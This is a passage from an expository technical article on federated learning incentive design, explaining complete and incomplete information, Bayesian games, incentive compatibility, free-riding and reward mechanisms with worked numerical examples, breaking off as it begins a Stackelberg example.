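# Complete and incomplete information in federated learning incentive games

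## Federated learning as a game, and what complete and incomplete information mean

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate holders, such as phones, hospitals or banks. Each holder trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the updated copy, and a central server merges the copies into one. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google named the method and gave its standard algorithm in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). Google later used the method in its Gboard phone keyboard. *A Comprehensive Survey of Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning* (Zeng, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) also lists Apple, the insurer Swiss Re and the drug-discovery project MELLODDY among the method's users.

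Each data holder bears the cost of its own share of the training, but everyone who receives the finished model benefits from it. This mismatch makes federated learning a subject for game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. The outcome of the game depends a good deal on what each participant knows. For example, a hospital may know exactly what it pays doctors to label its scans, while the organiser of the training and the other hospitals can only guess.

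### One training round

The clients hold the data, and the server combines their work and sets the rewards. Both terms cover the machine and whoever decides on its behalf, because a phone has no interests apart from its owner's.

Federated averaging, the algorithm of McMahan and colleagues, runs in rounds. At the start of round $t$ the server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current model, which is a long list of numbers $w_t$. Each chosen client $k$ then adjusts those numbers in small steps, each step reducing the model's error on some of the client's own examples, often for several passes over its data. It returns the adjusted model $w_{t+1}^k$. The server averages what comes back, weighting each client by its number of examples $n_k$ out of a total of $n$:

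$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

A client with 900 examples therefore counts nine times as much as one with 100. Averaging the parameters of two neural networks can give a very bad network if they started from different random points, but it works here because every client begins the round from the same $w_t$. In a test on handwritten digits, McMahan and colleagues trained two models from a shared start on separate small datasets, and the averaged model had a lower error on the full data than either of the two.

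Each client reports its own weight $n_k$, and the server has no data to check it against. In game-theoretic terms, this means a client can misreport $n_k$ when doing so benefits it.

A client's costs in federated learning depend on whether it is a personal device or an organisation. McMahan and colleagues considered phones with upload speeds of 1 MB/s or less, and treated computation costs as essentially negligible compared with communication costs. They therefore gave each client more local work per round, which cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. They also expected phones to volunteer only while plugged in, charged and on unmetered wi-fi, which leaves the owner with little to decide. Zeng and colleagues distinguish this "cross-device" learning, with a hundred to ten billion small devices, from "cross-silo" learning among fewer than a hundred companies or institutions. An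 institution may have to collect and clean its data before training, and some of its partners may be competitors. Maleki, Raghavan and Yousefian (2026), in *Incentive-Aware Federated Averaging with Performance Guarantees under Strategic Participation*, include collection, preprocessing and privacy among the costs that a simple price per example omits.

Privacy belongs on the list even though the raw data never leaves the client. McMahan and colleagues give the example of a simple text model with one parameter per word. If a client sends the gradient (the direction in which its data pushes the parameters), the nonzero entries reveal exactly which words the user typed. Large image networks are harder to attack this way, but it is still possible.

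A client weighs these costs against the benefit of a better model, and perhaps money or reputation. The shared model's value to the client is its improvement over the model the client could train alone. In *Federated Learning as a Network Effects Game* (2023), a client joins only if this improvement covers its cost of taking part. The client has to estimate the improvement from its belief about how a model's error falls as the number of examples grows.

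### Players, strategies and payoffs

A game consists of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff for each player that depends on everybody's strategies. Here the players are the clients and usually the server too. A client's strategy may be whether to join, how many examples to use, or how much random noise to add to its update for the sake of privacy. Zeng and colleagues write the payoff of client $i$ as

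$$\pi_i = p_i - c_i(q_i, \theta_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the payment, $q_i$ the contribution and $\theta_i$ the client's type, meaning the private facts that affect payoffs, such as its unit cost or the quality of its data. They count a share in the trained model as a form of payment. The server's payoff is the value of all the contributions together, less what it pays out.

Federated learning is collaborative computing, but most of the theory treats it as a non-cooperative game. The term goes back to Nash (1951), whose players in *Non-Cooperative Games* act independently, "without collaboration or communication with any of the others". In a cooperative game, players may form coalitions that an umpire enforces. Five banks could form one by signing a contract that obliges each to train on a million records, with a court as the umpire. Ten thousand phone owners have no such contract with each other,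 and a contract between each client and the server doesn't let one client hold another to anything. Tu, Zhu and colleagues (2021) write in *Incentive Mechanisms for Federated Learning* that there are no agreements among the players.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one if players may randomise. Procaccia, Shao and Shapira (2025), in *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents*, study clients that each want to reach a target accuracy at the lowest cost, and find that an equilibrium without randomising need not exist. Even the best equilibrium can cost arbitrarily more than cooperation. Maleki and colleagues let each client pick a dataset size between a minimum and a maximum, and assume a condition called strong monotonicity. It requires,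 roughly, that extra data become less worthwhile to a client the more it already contributes, and that this effect outweigh the influence of the other clients' choices. Under this condition, the game has exactly one equilibrium.

Often the server announces a reward and the clients then respond, which is called a Stackelberg game. The server solves the game backwards by working out how clients would respond to each possible reward, then choosing the reward that gives it the best outcome. To do that, it needs to know the clients' payoffs.

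### Complete, incomplete and imperfect information

Under complete information, every player's type and payoff function are common knowledge, meaning that all players know them, all know that all know them, and so on. Information is incomplete if at least one player does not know another's type or payoff function.

Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya (2025), in *Incentive-Based Federated Learning*, divide non-cooperative games in the same two ways. They define complete information as participants knowing everything about one another, "such as strategies, payoffs, and costs". Under incomplete information, participants lack full access to this knowledge, which they say makes the model more realistic but a good incentive scheme harder to design. The division is sound, but "strategies" should not be on the list without a qualification. This slip is common, and Tu and colleagues also list players' strategies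 as common knowledge in a game of complete information.

In a footnote to *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (1967), the economist John Harsanyi explains that complete and incomplete information concern the rules of the game, while perfect and imperfect information concern the moves players have made. The set of strategies open to a player is part of the rules, so a server that does not know whether a phone is able to train at all has incomplete information. The strategy a player has picked is a move, so a client that cannot see how much data its neighbour used this round has imperfect information, though it may still know everything about the neighbour's costs. Ohio State University's *Bayesian Games* lecture notes make the same distinction between uncertainty about payoffs and uncertainty about previous actions.

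Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya illustrate equilibrium with the prisoner's dilemma, a standard example of a game with complete information. The police question two suspects separately. If both stay silent, each serves one year. If both betray, each serves two. If only one betrays, he goes free and the other serves three. Both suspects know all the sentences, but neither sees the other's choice. If complete information required knowing that choice, the prisoner's dilemma would not qualify, and neither would any federated game in which clients decide at the same time. We could not then tell from the label whether costs are secret, which is what we want to know.

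### Harsanyi's method

Hidden payoffs create a difficulty that hidden moves do not. Suppose two clinics do not know each other's costs. The first clinic's best choice depends on what it believes about the second's costs. It also depends on what it thinks the second believes about the first's costs, and on what it thinks the second believes about the first's estimate of the second's costs. Harsanyi called these first-order, second-order and third-order expectations, and the series has no end. He thought this regress was the main reason the theory of games with incomplete information had made so little progress.

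Harsanyi replaced the game with another that has the same choices and payoffs but no unknown rules. The new game lists the types that each player could be. Before play begins, chance ("nature") draws a type for everyone from a known probability distribution, the common prior. Each player learns its own type but not the others'. All of them know the distribution, so the rules are common knowledge, and the only thing hidden from each player is which types the others drew. This turns incomplete information into imperfect information, which game theorists already knew how to handle.

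Harsanyi also showed that uncertainty about which strategies a player has can be modelled in the same way. An unavailable strategy can be treated as available but with a very low payoff. For example, a phone without enough memory to train can be modelled as one with an extremely high training cost.

In an example with invented numbers, two clinics each decide whether to train this round. The resulting model is worth 10 to each clinic if both train, 6 to each if only one does, and nothing if neither does. Training costs a low-cost clinic 3 and a high-cost clinic 5.

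Suppose first that costs are public. Before costs, training adds 6 to a clinic's payoff if the other clinic does not train and 4 if it does. A low-cost clinic trains either way, while a high-cost clinic trains only if the other does not. So two low-cost clinics both train, and in a mixed pair only the low-cost clinic does. Two high-cost clinics have three equilibria. In two of them, one clinic trains and the other benefits without training. In the third, each trains with probability 1/2.

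Now let each clinic know only its own cost, and let the common prior be that a clinic is low-cost with probability 0.6, independently of the other. A strategy is now a rule that gives an action for each type the clinic might turn out to be. A low-cost clinic still trains in every case. A high-cost clinic reasons that its partner will train with probability at least 0.6. If the probability is exactly 0.6, the comparison is:

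- train: $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 6 - 5 = 3.4$
- stay out: $0.6 \times 6 + 0.4 \times 0 = 3.6$

A high-cost clinic does better by staying out, and its advantage grows if its partner is even more likely to train. So the game has only one equilibrium, in which low-cost clinics train and high-cost clinics do not. This is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, a Nash equilibrium in which each type does its best given its beliefs about the others' types. With probability $0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.16$, both clinics are high-cost, nobody trains, and both get nothing. If either had known the other's cost, it could have trained and gained 1, and its partner would have gained 6.

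The result depends on the prior. If the probability that a clinic is low-cost falls from 0.6 to 0.4, a high-cost clinic that expects its partner to train only if the partner is low-cost gets 2.6 from training and 2.4 from staying out, so staying out is no longer its best choice. In the symmetric equilibrium, a high-cost clinic now trains with probability 1/6.

Harsanyi's argument for such a prior, according to the Ohio State notes, is that people with the same information should hold the same beliefs, so any difference in belief must come from a difference in information that the model has left out. The notes object that this is a matter of faith, and that nobody could write down a model that went back far enough. Harsanyi's own *Games with Incomplete Information Played by 'Bayesian' Players, Part III* separates consistent games, in which one distribution can generate everybody's beliefs,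 from inconsistent games, in which no distribution can. Two clinics that simply disagree about the odds that a third is low-cost are playing an inconsistent game.

In federated learning, the assumption seems most plausible for a large, stable population of phones, whose average behaviour a server can measure, and much less plausible for six hospitals. It can be hard to justify even for phones. In *DaringFed* (Xin, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a device's spare computing power changes with its location and battery, and the server has to estimate the distribution as it goes along.

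Federated learning researchers have adopted this format almost unchanged. *A Bayesian Incentive Mechanism for Poison-Resilient Federated Learning* (2025) models each training round as a Bayesian game between the server and the clients. Each client has a private type, benevolent or malicious, and chooses whether to send an honest or a poisoned update. Under the common prior, a client is malicious with probability $f$. A type can easily become a mere label in such a definition. Here, a client's payoff is its payment minus a cost that is the same for all clients, so the formula includes no motive for a malicious client that a benevolent one lacks.

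### Individual rationality and incentive compatibility

Two conditions recur in nearly every scheme for paying clients. Individual rationality (IR) holds if no client does worse by taking part than by staying out. Incentive compatibility (IC) holds if no client gains by posing as another type.

Surveys usually state IR as a payoff of at least zero, which is right only if staying out is worth zero. A hospital with a decent model of its own can benefit from that model without joining, so it will stay out of a scheme that gives it a payoff only slightly above zero.

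IC takes two forms, depending on how the scheme deals with clients' private information. In *Regulating Clients' Noise Adding in Federated Learning without Verification* (2023), clients' types are private and only their distribution is common knowledge. The server asks each client to report its type, knowing that the report may be false, and adds a reward meant to make honesty in the client's interest. In other schemes the server publishes a list of deals, one designed for each type, without asking clients for their types. A client then lies, in effect, by picking a deal meant for another type.

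Suppose, again with invented numbers, that processing a batch of images costs one client 1 and another client 2, and that the server wants ten batches from the low-cost client and four from the high-cost client. If the server offers to cover their costs, paying 10 for ten batches and 8 for four, IR holds for both clients but IC fails, because the low-cost client breaks even on its own deal and would make $8 - 4 = 4$ on the other. To stop it switching, the server has to raise the payment for ten batches to 14. The extra 4 is an information rent, the surplus a client keeps because the server does not know its type.

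IC has stronger and weaker versions. In a stronger version, honesty is best whatever the others do, so participants need no beliefs about each other. The Ohio State notes give the example of an auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so that bidding one's true valuation is best regardless of the other bids. A weaker version requires only that honesty be best on average, given the prior and assuming the others are honest. If the prior is wrong, a scheme that is IC only in this weaker sense may no longer be IC.

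### Who is ignorant of what

"Incomplete information" covers situations that have little in common in practice, and Xin and colleagues sort earlier work by whose ignorance it deals with.

Most of that work concerns what the server does not know about the clients. According to *On the Effect of Defections in Federated Learning* (2023), the server knows neither the devices' computing resources nor the size of their datasets. It also cannot judge the quality of the data, because the usual measures of what a dataset adds to a model need the raw data. The server lacks this information because of the feature that makes federated learning attractive, which is that the data stays on the clients' devices.

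Clients may also not know one another's costs, like the two clinics. This matters only if one client's action changes what another would want to do. Maleki and colleagues give a payoff in which it doesn't. Client $i$ gains a fixed amount from each example that any client uses, with its own examples worth one unit each, and each of its own examples costs it $\lambda_i$. Client $i$ then contributes its maximum if $\lambda_i$ is below 1 and its minimum if it is above, so learning the other clients' costs would not change its choice. The clinics' payoffs have diminishing returns, since a second contributor adds less than a first, so each clinic's best choice depends on the other's cost.

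Clients can sometimes reach a Nash equilibrium by observing each other's choices, without knowing each other's costs. In the training scheme of Maleki and colleagues, the server sends every client the current list of dataset sizes each round, and each client adjusts its own size using only its own marginal cost and payoff. If the paper's monotonicity condition holds, the sizes converge to the equilibrium. The scheme does assume that clients follow the adjustment rule and report their sizes honestly.

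Lastly, clients may lack information about the server. Xin and colleagues consider clients that arrive one at a time and must immediately accept or refuse a reward. A client's cost depends partly on its own computing power, which the server cannot see, and partly on the bandwidth the server will give it, which the client cannot see. The client may therefore be unable to tell whether the reward covers its cost. They call this two-sided incomplete information, and note that most earlier work had hidden information on only one side.

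### Hidden types and hidden actions

Harsanyi's line between rules and moves reappears in the economics of contracts as the difference between hidden types and hidden actions. A type is something a client is or has, such as old hardware or badly labelled scans. An action is something it does, such as skipping half the training it promised. Hidden types lead to adverse selection, for example when a flat payment drives away the clients with the best and most expensive data. Hidden actions lead to moral hazard, for example when clients skimp because nobody can tell. The two can occur separately or together:

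| | The server sees what clients do | The server does not see what clients do |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs and data quality are public** | A client with published costs trains on the server's own monitored hardware | Everybody knows what an hour of training costs, but not who did the hour |
| **Costs or data quality are private** | The server can measure each contribution but not what it cost the client | The server knows neither how good the data is nor how carefully the client trained |

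Hidden types and hidden actions need different remedies because a reward can change what a client does but cannot quickly change its type, such as whether it is a small clinic or a large one. When types are hidden, the server can only offer a set of deals designed so that each client chooses the one meant for its type. When actions are hidden, the server can tie the payment to something it can check.

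Tian, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *A Contract Theory based Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning*, put both problems into one model. A client with data quality $\theta_i$ pays a registration fee $f_i$, trains with effort $e_i$ between 0 and 1, and collects a reward $R_i$ if its model passes an accuracy test, which happens with probability $\theta_i e_i$. Effort costs it $\tfrac{c}{2}e_i^2$, so its payoff is

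$$U_i = \theta_i e_i R_i - f_i - \tfrac{c}{2}e_i^2$$

Individual rationality (IR) requires $U_i \ge 0$. Incentive compatibility (IC) requires that $U_i$ be at least what the client would get by choosing the fee and reward meant for any other type and adjusting its effort accordingly. Offering a fee and reward for each type deals with hidden quality, and paying only for models that pass the test deals with hidden effort.

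In Tian and colleagues' model, only the client's quality $\theta_i$ is private information. They describe both quality and effort as private "types", but in their solution the client chooses its effort. Setting the derivative of $U_i$ with respect to $e_i$ to zero gives $e_i = \theta_i R_i / c$, so effort rises with the reward. Anyone who knew $\theta_i$ and the terms of the contract could calculate the effort without observing the training.

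## Why clients contribute too little even when all costs are known

Hidden costs left the two clinics of the previous section without a model 16 percent of the time. Publishing the costs would have prevented that loss, but the clinics would still have contributed less than is best for the two of them together, because each bears the full cost of its own training and shares the benefit with the other.

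### The contribution game

Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022), in *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, consider clients that all want the same model and draw their examples from the same source, so that an example is worth the same whoever supplies it. A model trained on $m$ examples has accuracy $a(m)$, which rises with $m$ but with diminishing returns. Client $i$ pays $c_i$ for each example. A client working alone gets

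$$u_i(m) = a(m) - c_i m$$

and does best to keep gathering until the next example adds exactly $c_i$ to its accuracy.

To get numbers out of the model, Karimireddy and colleagues use the curve $a(m) = a_{opt} - 2\sqrt{k/m}$, or zero where that is negative. Here $a_{opt}$ is the best accuracy that any amount of data could give and $k$ measures how hard the problem is. The slope of the curve is $\sqrt{k}\,m^{-3/2}$. Setting the slope equal to $c_i$ gives the amount a client gathers alone, and its payoff:

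$$m_i^* = k^{1/3} c_i^{-2/3}, \qquad u_i(m_i^*) = a_{opt} - 3(k c_i)^{1/3}$$

So a client whose examples cost eight times as much gathers a quarter as many. If the payoff formula comes out negative, the client does better to gather nothing, which happens when $c_i$ is above $a_{opt}^3/27k$. (The paper prints this threshold as $a_{opt}^3/3k$, which does not follow from its own payoff formula and appears to be a slip.)

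### Only the cheapest client contributes

In standard federated learning, the server pools everyone's contributions and gives every client the resulting model. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that under this scheme, when all costs are common knowledge, only the client with the lowest unit cost contributes in equilibrium, and it contributes exactly what it would have gathered alone. They call this catastrophic free-riding.

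Call the total amount of data in equilibrium $M$. Every client receives the same model, so one more example would improve accuracy by the same amount for each of them, namely the slope of the accuracy curve at $M$. A client that contributes must have a unit cost equal to this slope, since it would add data if its cost were lower and cut back if its cost were higher. Two clients with different costs therefore cannot both contribute. The only contributor must be the client with the lowest cost, because if a client with a higher cost supplied the data, the slope would equal that higher cost and the lowest-cost client would gain by adding more. Since the pool contains only its own data, the lowest-cost client contributes as much as it would alone.

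The clients in this theorem openly contribute nothing, and the other clients predicted this from the published costs. Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya, by contrast, describe deceptive free-riders who send the server's own model back unchanged or with a little noise added to disguise it.

In an invented example, ten clients train a model whose accuracy on $m$ examples is $1 - 2/\sqrt{m}$. The cheapest client has a unit cost of 0.001, and the others have costs of 0.002 or more. The cheapest client gathers $0.001^{-2/3} = 100$ examples, which gives an accuracy of 0.80. A client with cost 0.002 would gather 63 examples alone, but it can already use the cheapest client's 100, so it gathers none.

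One more example at this point would raise the accuracy of each client by 0.001, or by 0.01 across all ten, and would cost the cheapest client 0.001. The group would get back ten times what it spent. The total that maximises the ten payoffs together is the one at which an extra example is worth 0.001 to the whole group:

$$10\,M^{-3/2} = 0.001, \qquad M = 10^{8/3} \approx 464$$

Accuracy would then be about 0.91. The shortfall grows with the number of clients, since the equilibrium does not depend on that number. With ten thousand clients, the best total would be about 46,000 examples, and the client with the lowest cost would still gather 100.

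Still, no client has a reason to leave, so individual rationality (IR) is satisfied. The client with the lowest cost gets 0.70, the same as it would training alone, and a client with cost 0.002 gets 0.80 instead of 0.62. The loss is easy to overlook because each client compares the federation with training alone and finds it at least as good.

Karimireddy and colleagues apply the result to self-driving cars. In their model, if a government requires carmakers to share their driving data so that each can train on a larger pool, the carmakers collect less data, until each trains on about as much as before.

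### Problems that no client would tackle alone

A discouraging corollary of the theorem is that if the problem is so hard, or data so expensive, that no client would gather any data alone, then no client gathers any in the federation either. Suppose the lowest unit cost among ten clients is 0.05 and the others are slightly higher. Working alone, the client with the lowest cost would get a payoff of about −0.11, so it gathers nothing. Yet if the group gathered 34 examples at that cost, every client would have a model with accuracy 0.66, and the ten payoffs would total nearly 4.9. Many people would give problems like this as the reason for federated learning.

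The proof of this corollary needs one client to be strictly the cheapest. If two clients have the same unit cost of 0.04, each would spend 0.342 alone on about 8.5 examples to reach an accuracy of 0.316, so neither would contribute. But if each expects the other to gather half of those examples, each gets $0.316 - 0.171 = 0.145$, and neither gains by changing its amount. This is a second equilibrium, in which the problem gets solved. Any difference in cost breaks it, because the cheaper client would want a larger total than the more expensive one.

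When several clients tie exactly for the lowest cost and only they would train, the total is fixed, but any division of the work between them is an equilibrium. Maleki and colleagues show how clients could settle on one of these equilibria without payments. They add a small term for the group's welfare to the rule each client uses to adjust its dataset size from round to round. The weight on that term shrinks over the rounds, and the average of the clients' choices converges to the equilibrium with the highest welfare. Because the method only chooses among equilibria, it can divide the 100 examples more fairly but cannot raise the total to 464. It also relies on selfish clients including the welfare term in their own calculations.

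### Making each client pay for what it receives

With known costs, the remedy is simple in principle. If the total rose from 100 to 464, the nine clients that gather nothing would gain 0.107 each, or 0.965 altogether, while the lowest-cost client would lose 0.257. The nine could compensate that client several times over, but no rule makes them do so.

Alkarmi, Chen and Liu (2026), in *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design*, adapt such a rule from the economics of public goods. For every example in the pool, each client pays what that example is worth to it at the margin, and each client gets back the cost of the examples it gathered. In the case of the ten clients, an extra example at a total of 464 adds 0.0001 to each client's accuracy. Ten clients paying 0.0001 for each of 464 examples raise 0.464, which is exactly what the cheapest client spent:

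| | Equilibrium without payments | Best total without payments | Best total with marginal prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Examples** | 100 | 464 | 464 |
| **Accuracy** | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| **Payoff of the cheapest client** | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.86 |
| **Payoff of each other client** | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| **All ten payoffs together** | 7.90 | 8.61 | 8.61 |

The middle column is not an equilibrium, because the client with the lowest cost would reduce its contribution to 100. Everyone is better off in the last column than in the first.

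Alkarmi and colleagues also drop the assumption that all examples are equally useful to all clients. They weight each pair of clients by how relevant one's data is to the other's task, and a client pays more for data that helps it more. Each client proposes a contribution and a price for every participant, and the rule for combining the proposals prevents clients from influencing the prices they pay. Every Nash equilibrium of this process maximises joint payoff, provided at least three clients benefit from each client's data. The guarantee applies only in equilibrium, which clients that don't know one another's payoffs would first have to reach.

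They compare this rule with payments based on the Shapley value, which credits a client with its average contribution to every possible smaller group of clients. A smaller group has less data, so each example is worth more. Shapley payments therefore reward clients for value that their data would have created in groups that never formed, and when clients are alike, their total contribution at equilibrium exceeds the optimum. When clients' data differs, some may do worse than if they trained alone. Payments can therefore make contributions too high as well as too low, even with complete information. A server that knows the costs can also encourage contributions without money, by giving weaker models to clients that contribute less.

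### Clients whose data differs

If examples are interchangeable, the only questions are how many to gather and who bears the burden. Procaccia and colleagues study clients that care about accuracy on their own kind of data, such as hospitals with different patients. To check that the source of the examples matters, they trained handwriting models on examples from two writers, repeating each run 100 times. For a fixed number of examples, the model's error on the first writer's test data fell steadily as that writer's share of the training data grew.

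In their game, each client wants a model that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, errs on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its own data. A client that meets this target gets a payoff of 1, minus the cost of the examples it contributed. Meeting the target alone is assumed to be worth the cost for every client, so each client tries to meet it at the lowest cost, using other clients' data if possible.

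Some games have no stable division of labour, meaning no equilibrium in pure strategies (strategies without randomising). Their example has three clients and three kinds of case, A, B and C. The pooled model is certain to be right only on kinds in its training data.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Client 1** | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| **Client 2** | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| **Client 3** | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |

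Each client tolerates errors on a third of its cases and is content to meet that target with probability 1/3. Client 1 therefore needs the pool to contain a B with probability at least 1/3, and one example from either itself or client 2 is enough. In the same way, client 2 can rely on client 3, and client 3 on client 1. As a result, no choice of who contributes is stable. If client 1 contributes, client 3 has no need to, which leaves client 2 with nobody to rely on. Client 2 then contributes, and client 1 would rather stop. If client 1 does not contribute, client 3 must, so client 2 need not, and client 1 then has to.

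By Nash's theorem, the game still has an equilibrium in which the clients randomise. If every client has the same cost $c$ per example, each contributes with probability $1 - c$. A given client and the one it relies on then both stay idle with probability $c^2$, in which case the client misses a target it could have met at an acceptable cost.

Even when costs and data are common knowledge, one client may contribute nothing while another gathers far more examples than the two would need if both contributed. Suppose Alice and Bob each see two kinds of case, and the kind that is common for one is rare for the other. The rare kind makes up 2 percent of a client's cases, the tolerated error is 1 percent and the required confidence is 95 percent. If each contributes one example, the pool contains both kinds with probability $0.98^2 \approx 0.96$, so two examples are enough for both clients. In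 another equilibrium, Alice contributes nothing and Bob gathers 149 examples, the fewest that give him a 95 percent chance of seeing his rare kind. Alice has no reason to contribute because Bob's examples already meet her requirement.

Alice and Bob could at least agree on the good equilibrium in that example, but Procaccia and colleagues also construct a case in which even the best equilibrium is wasteful. Here Alice's data consists of many rare kinds, at most one of which is an exception with an unusual label. Bob occasionally sees a special case that reveals whether there is an exception. He can meet his target with no data, so in every equilibrium he contributes nothing and Alice has to check every kind herself. If Bob gathered enough data to find his special case, Alice would need only enough data to find a single exception.

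The ratio between the cost of the best equilibrium and that of the cheapest cooperative solution grows without limit as the tolerated error $\varepsilon$ shrinks, but only with the logarithm of $1/\varepsilon$. Going by the sample counts in the proof, with equal unit costs and 95 percent confidence, the ratio reaches two only when $\varepsilon$ is around one in six million. The construction rules out a general bound on the waste, but it is weak evidence that real federations waste that much. The lopsided equilibrium of Alice and Bob seems to me a more practical worry.

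Even if a planner knows every client's data distribution and costs, and can order each client to supply a given number of examples, the lowest-cost plan is hard to compute. Each training example rules out some wrong models, and finding the fewest examples that rule out all of them includes the set cover problem as a special case. Set cover asks for the smallest number of given sets that together include every item. It is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large instance in reasonable time. Even with a single client, deciding whether a given number of examples is enough is NP-hard.

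An approximate plan is much easier to find. Take two candidate models that disagree on a fraction $d_i$ of client $i$'s cases. If client $i$ supplies $m_i$ examples, the chance that none of the pooled examples tells the two models apart is the product of the terms $(1 - d_i)^{m_i}$. Taking logarithms turns the requirement that this chance be small into a condition that is linear in the $m_i$:

$$\sum_i m_i \log(1 - d_i) \le \log\frac{\delta}{H}$$

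where $H$ is the number of candidate models. Minimising total cost under all such conditions is a linear program, a kind of problem that computers solve routinely. Its cost is at most $1 + \log H / \log(1/\delta)$ times the minimum. In a test on handwriting data with between 5 and 50 candidate models, the linear program asked for 1.7 to 4.2 times as many examples as the true minimum.

The planner needs the disagreement rates $d_i$, which only the clients can measure, so a client could misreport them to get a smaller quota. Procaccia and colleagues prevent this with a scheme called pay-what-you-contribute, in which the planner pays client $i$ its cost $c_i m_i$ plus a constant. An honest client meets its quota, gets its costs back and ends up with a payoff of 1 plus the constant. No lie can give it more, whatever the others report, so the scheme is strategy-proof.

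The guarantee covers only lies about data, because the planner knows the unit costs. If costs were private, clients would overstate them, a problem that auctions address. Honesty is also only one of a client's best choices, since a client with all its costs reimbursed loses nothing by misreporting its data so that it gathers more than it should. The payments also need funding. For two clients, Procaccia and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the approximate plan, no other payment that depends on a client's report only through the resulting contributions is strategy-proof. The constant may be negative, so the planner can recover some of the money as a fee, but a client will pay no more than it would cost to reach the target alone. That cost depends on the client's private data, so the planner does not know exactly how large a fee the client will accept.

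### Joining or staying out

In the games so far, data from others makes a client's own data less valuable to it, so each client has less reason to contribute as others contribute more. In *Federated Learning as a Network Effects Game*, by contrast, each client has a fixed dataset and decides only whether to join. Clients that stay out do not get the model. The model improves as more clients join, which gives the remaining clients a stronger reason to join.

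Each client starts with the same expectation, $K$, of how many clients will take part, and joins if its gain with $K$ participants covers its cost. The clients then see how many actually joined, update $K$ and decide again. A value of $K$ is an equilibrium if exactly $K$ clients join when all of them expect $K$ participants.

For example, suppose ten clients each hold one noisy measurement of the same quantity. If $K$ of them pool their measurements, the expected squared error falls from 1 to $1/K$, a gain of $1 - 1/K$. The cost of joining is 0.6 for four clients, 0.7 for three and 0.95 for the other three.

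- If everyone expects two participants, the gain is 0.5 and nobody joins.
- If everyone expects three, the gain is 0.67 and the four cheapest join. With four the gain is 0.75, so the next three join as well. With seven it is 0.86, which is too little for the last three, and there the process stops.

Seven participants and zero participants are both stable equilibria, with a tipping point between them just above two. Even when the clients know all ten costs, they may end up at zero because each expects the others to stay away.

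The server can therefore pay the costs of just three of the cheapest clients, 1.8 in total, and the other four will follow without payment. Paying all seven would cost 4.5. *Federated Learning as a Network Effects Game* proves that, when clients have equal amounts of data, the cheapest way to reach the highest equilibrium is to pay the lowest-cost clients just enough to get past each tipping point. The saving depends on the clients' costs, and if each client's cost equals its gain at every size, the server has to pay all of them. The strategy also assumes that the server knows which clients have low costs and where the tipping points lie.

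For the same reason, clients can leave a federation one after another until none remain, since each departure lowers the gain for those who stay. *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (2025) derives thresholds for such "domino exits" under more general rules.

### Keeping clients in by changing the average

A client may also leave because the shared model performs worse on the client's data than the model it already has. In that case, adding participants doesn't help unless the server combines the models differently. *Federated Learning by Utility-Constrained Stochastic Aggregation for Improving Rational Participation* (Yashwanth, Singh and colleagues, 2026) simulates clients that test the shared model on held-out data each round and take part only if it beats their own.

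Under this rule, ordinary federated averaging breaks down. The first average of very different models is poor, so most clients reject it. The server then gets fewer updates, and the next model is even worse. Participation stayed below 12 percent. On the more uneven split of CIFAR-10, an image dataset with ten classes, final accuracy was 17 percent, not far above the 10 percent expected from guessing.

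FedUCA chooses the weights for averaging clients' updates so that more clients want to stay. Each client knows the weight its update received, so it can subtract that update from the shared model and work out how accurate the model would be for it at any other weight. The client fits a simple curve to the results and sends the server the curve's three parameters and the lowest accuracy it will accept. The server then looks for weights that bring every client above its minimum, or as near as possible.

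Participation rose to between 51 and 54 percent, and accuracy on the same CIFAR-10 split rose to 67 percent. A fairer comparison is federated averaging with compulsory participation in the first five rounds, which reached 48 percent accuracy. On the less uneven split of CIFAR-100, a harder dataset, the compulsory early rounds nearly closed the gap, with 48.9 percent accuracy against 50.2 percent.

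The server in FedUCA plans with several sets of weights, requires that each client be satisfied on average across them, and then uses the average of the sets. As a client's weight increases, its accuracy rises more and more slowly and then falls, so the client does at least as well with the average weight as it does on average across the sets. With five sets instead of one, participation on CIFAR-10 rose from 29 to 53 percent. Yashwanth and colleagues credit the randomness, but the server could have chosen the averaged weights in the first place, so randomising cannot make any new outcome possible. It more likely helps by building a safety margin into the plan.

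Weights chosen to keep clients in differ from the weights that would best serve the original training goal, and Yashwanth and colleagues show that the resulting error may not vanish however long training continues. They also assume that clients care only about accuracy and bear no cost for computing or gathering data, so the method does not address free-riding in the contribution game. The method also works only if clients report their curves and minimums honestly. A hospital that overstated its minimum would push the server to shift weight in its favour, and the server could not check the claim.

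## Sharing a reward among clients who do or do not know each other's costs

If clients gather too little data for the shared model, the server can pay them to gather more. It has to make its offer before it sees how they respond, so it needs a way to predict what they will do.

### The server moves first

In the Stackelberg game between server and clients, the server finds its best reward by backward induction. It works out how the clients would respond to each possible reward, then chooses the reward that is best for itself given those responses. That reward and the clients' best responses to it form a Stackelberg equilibrium.

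Javaherian, Turney and colleagues (2025), in *Incentive-Compatible Federated Learning with Stackelberg Game Modeling*, give a short example. In round $t$, the server announces a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that scales every client's reward. Client $i$ then chooses $\tau_i$, the number of passes to make over its data, and gets

$$\gamma\,\omega_i \tau_i - c_i \tau_i^2$$

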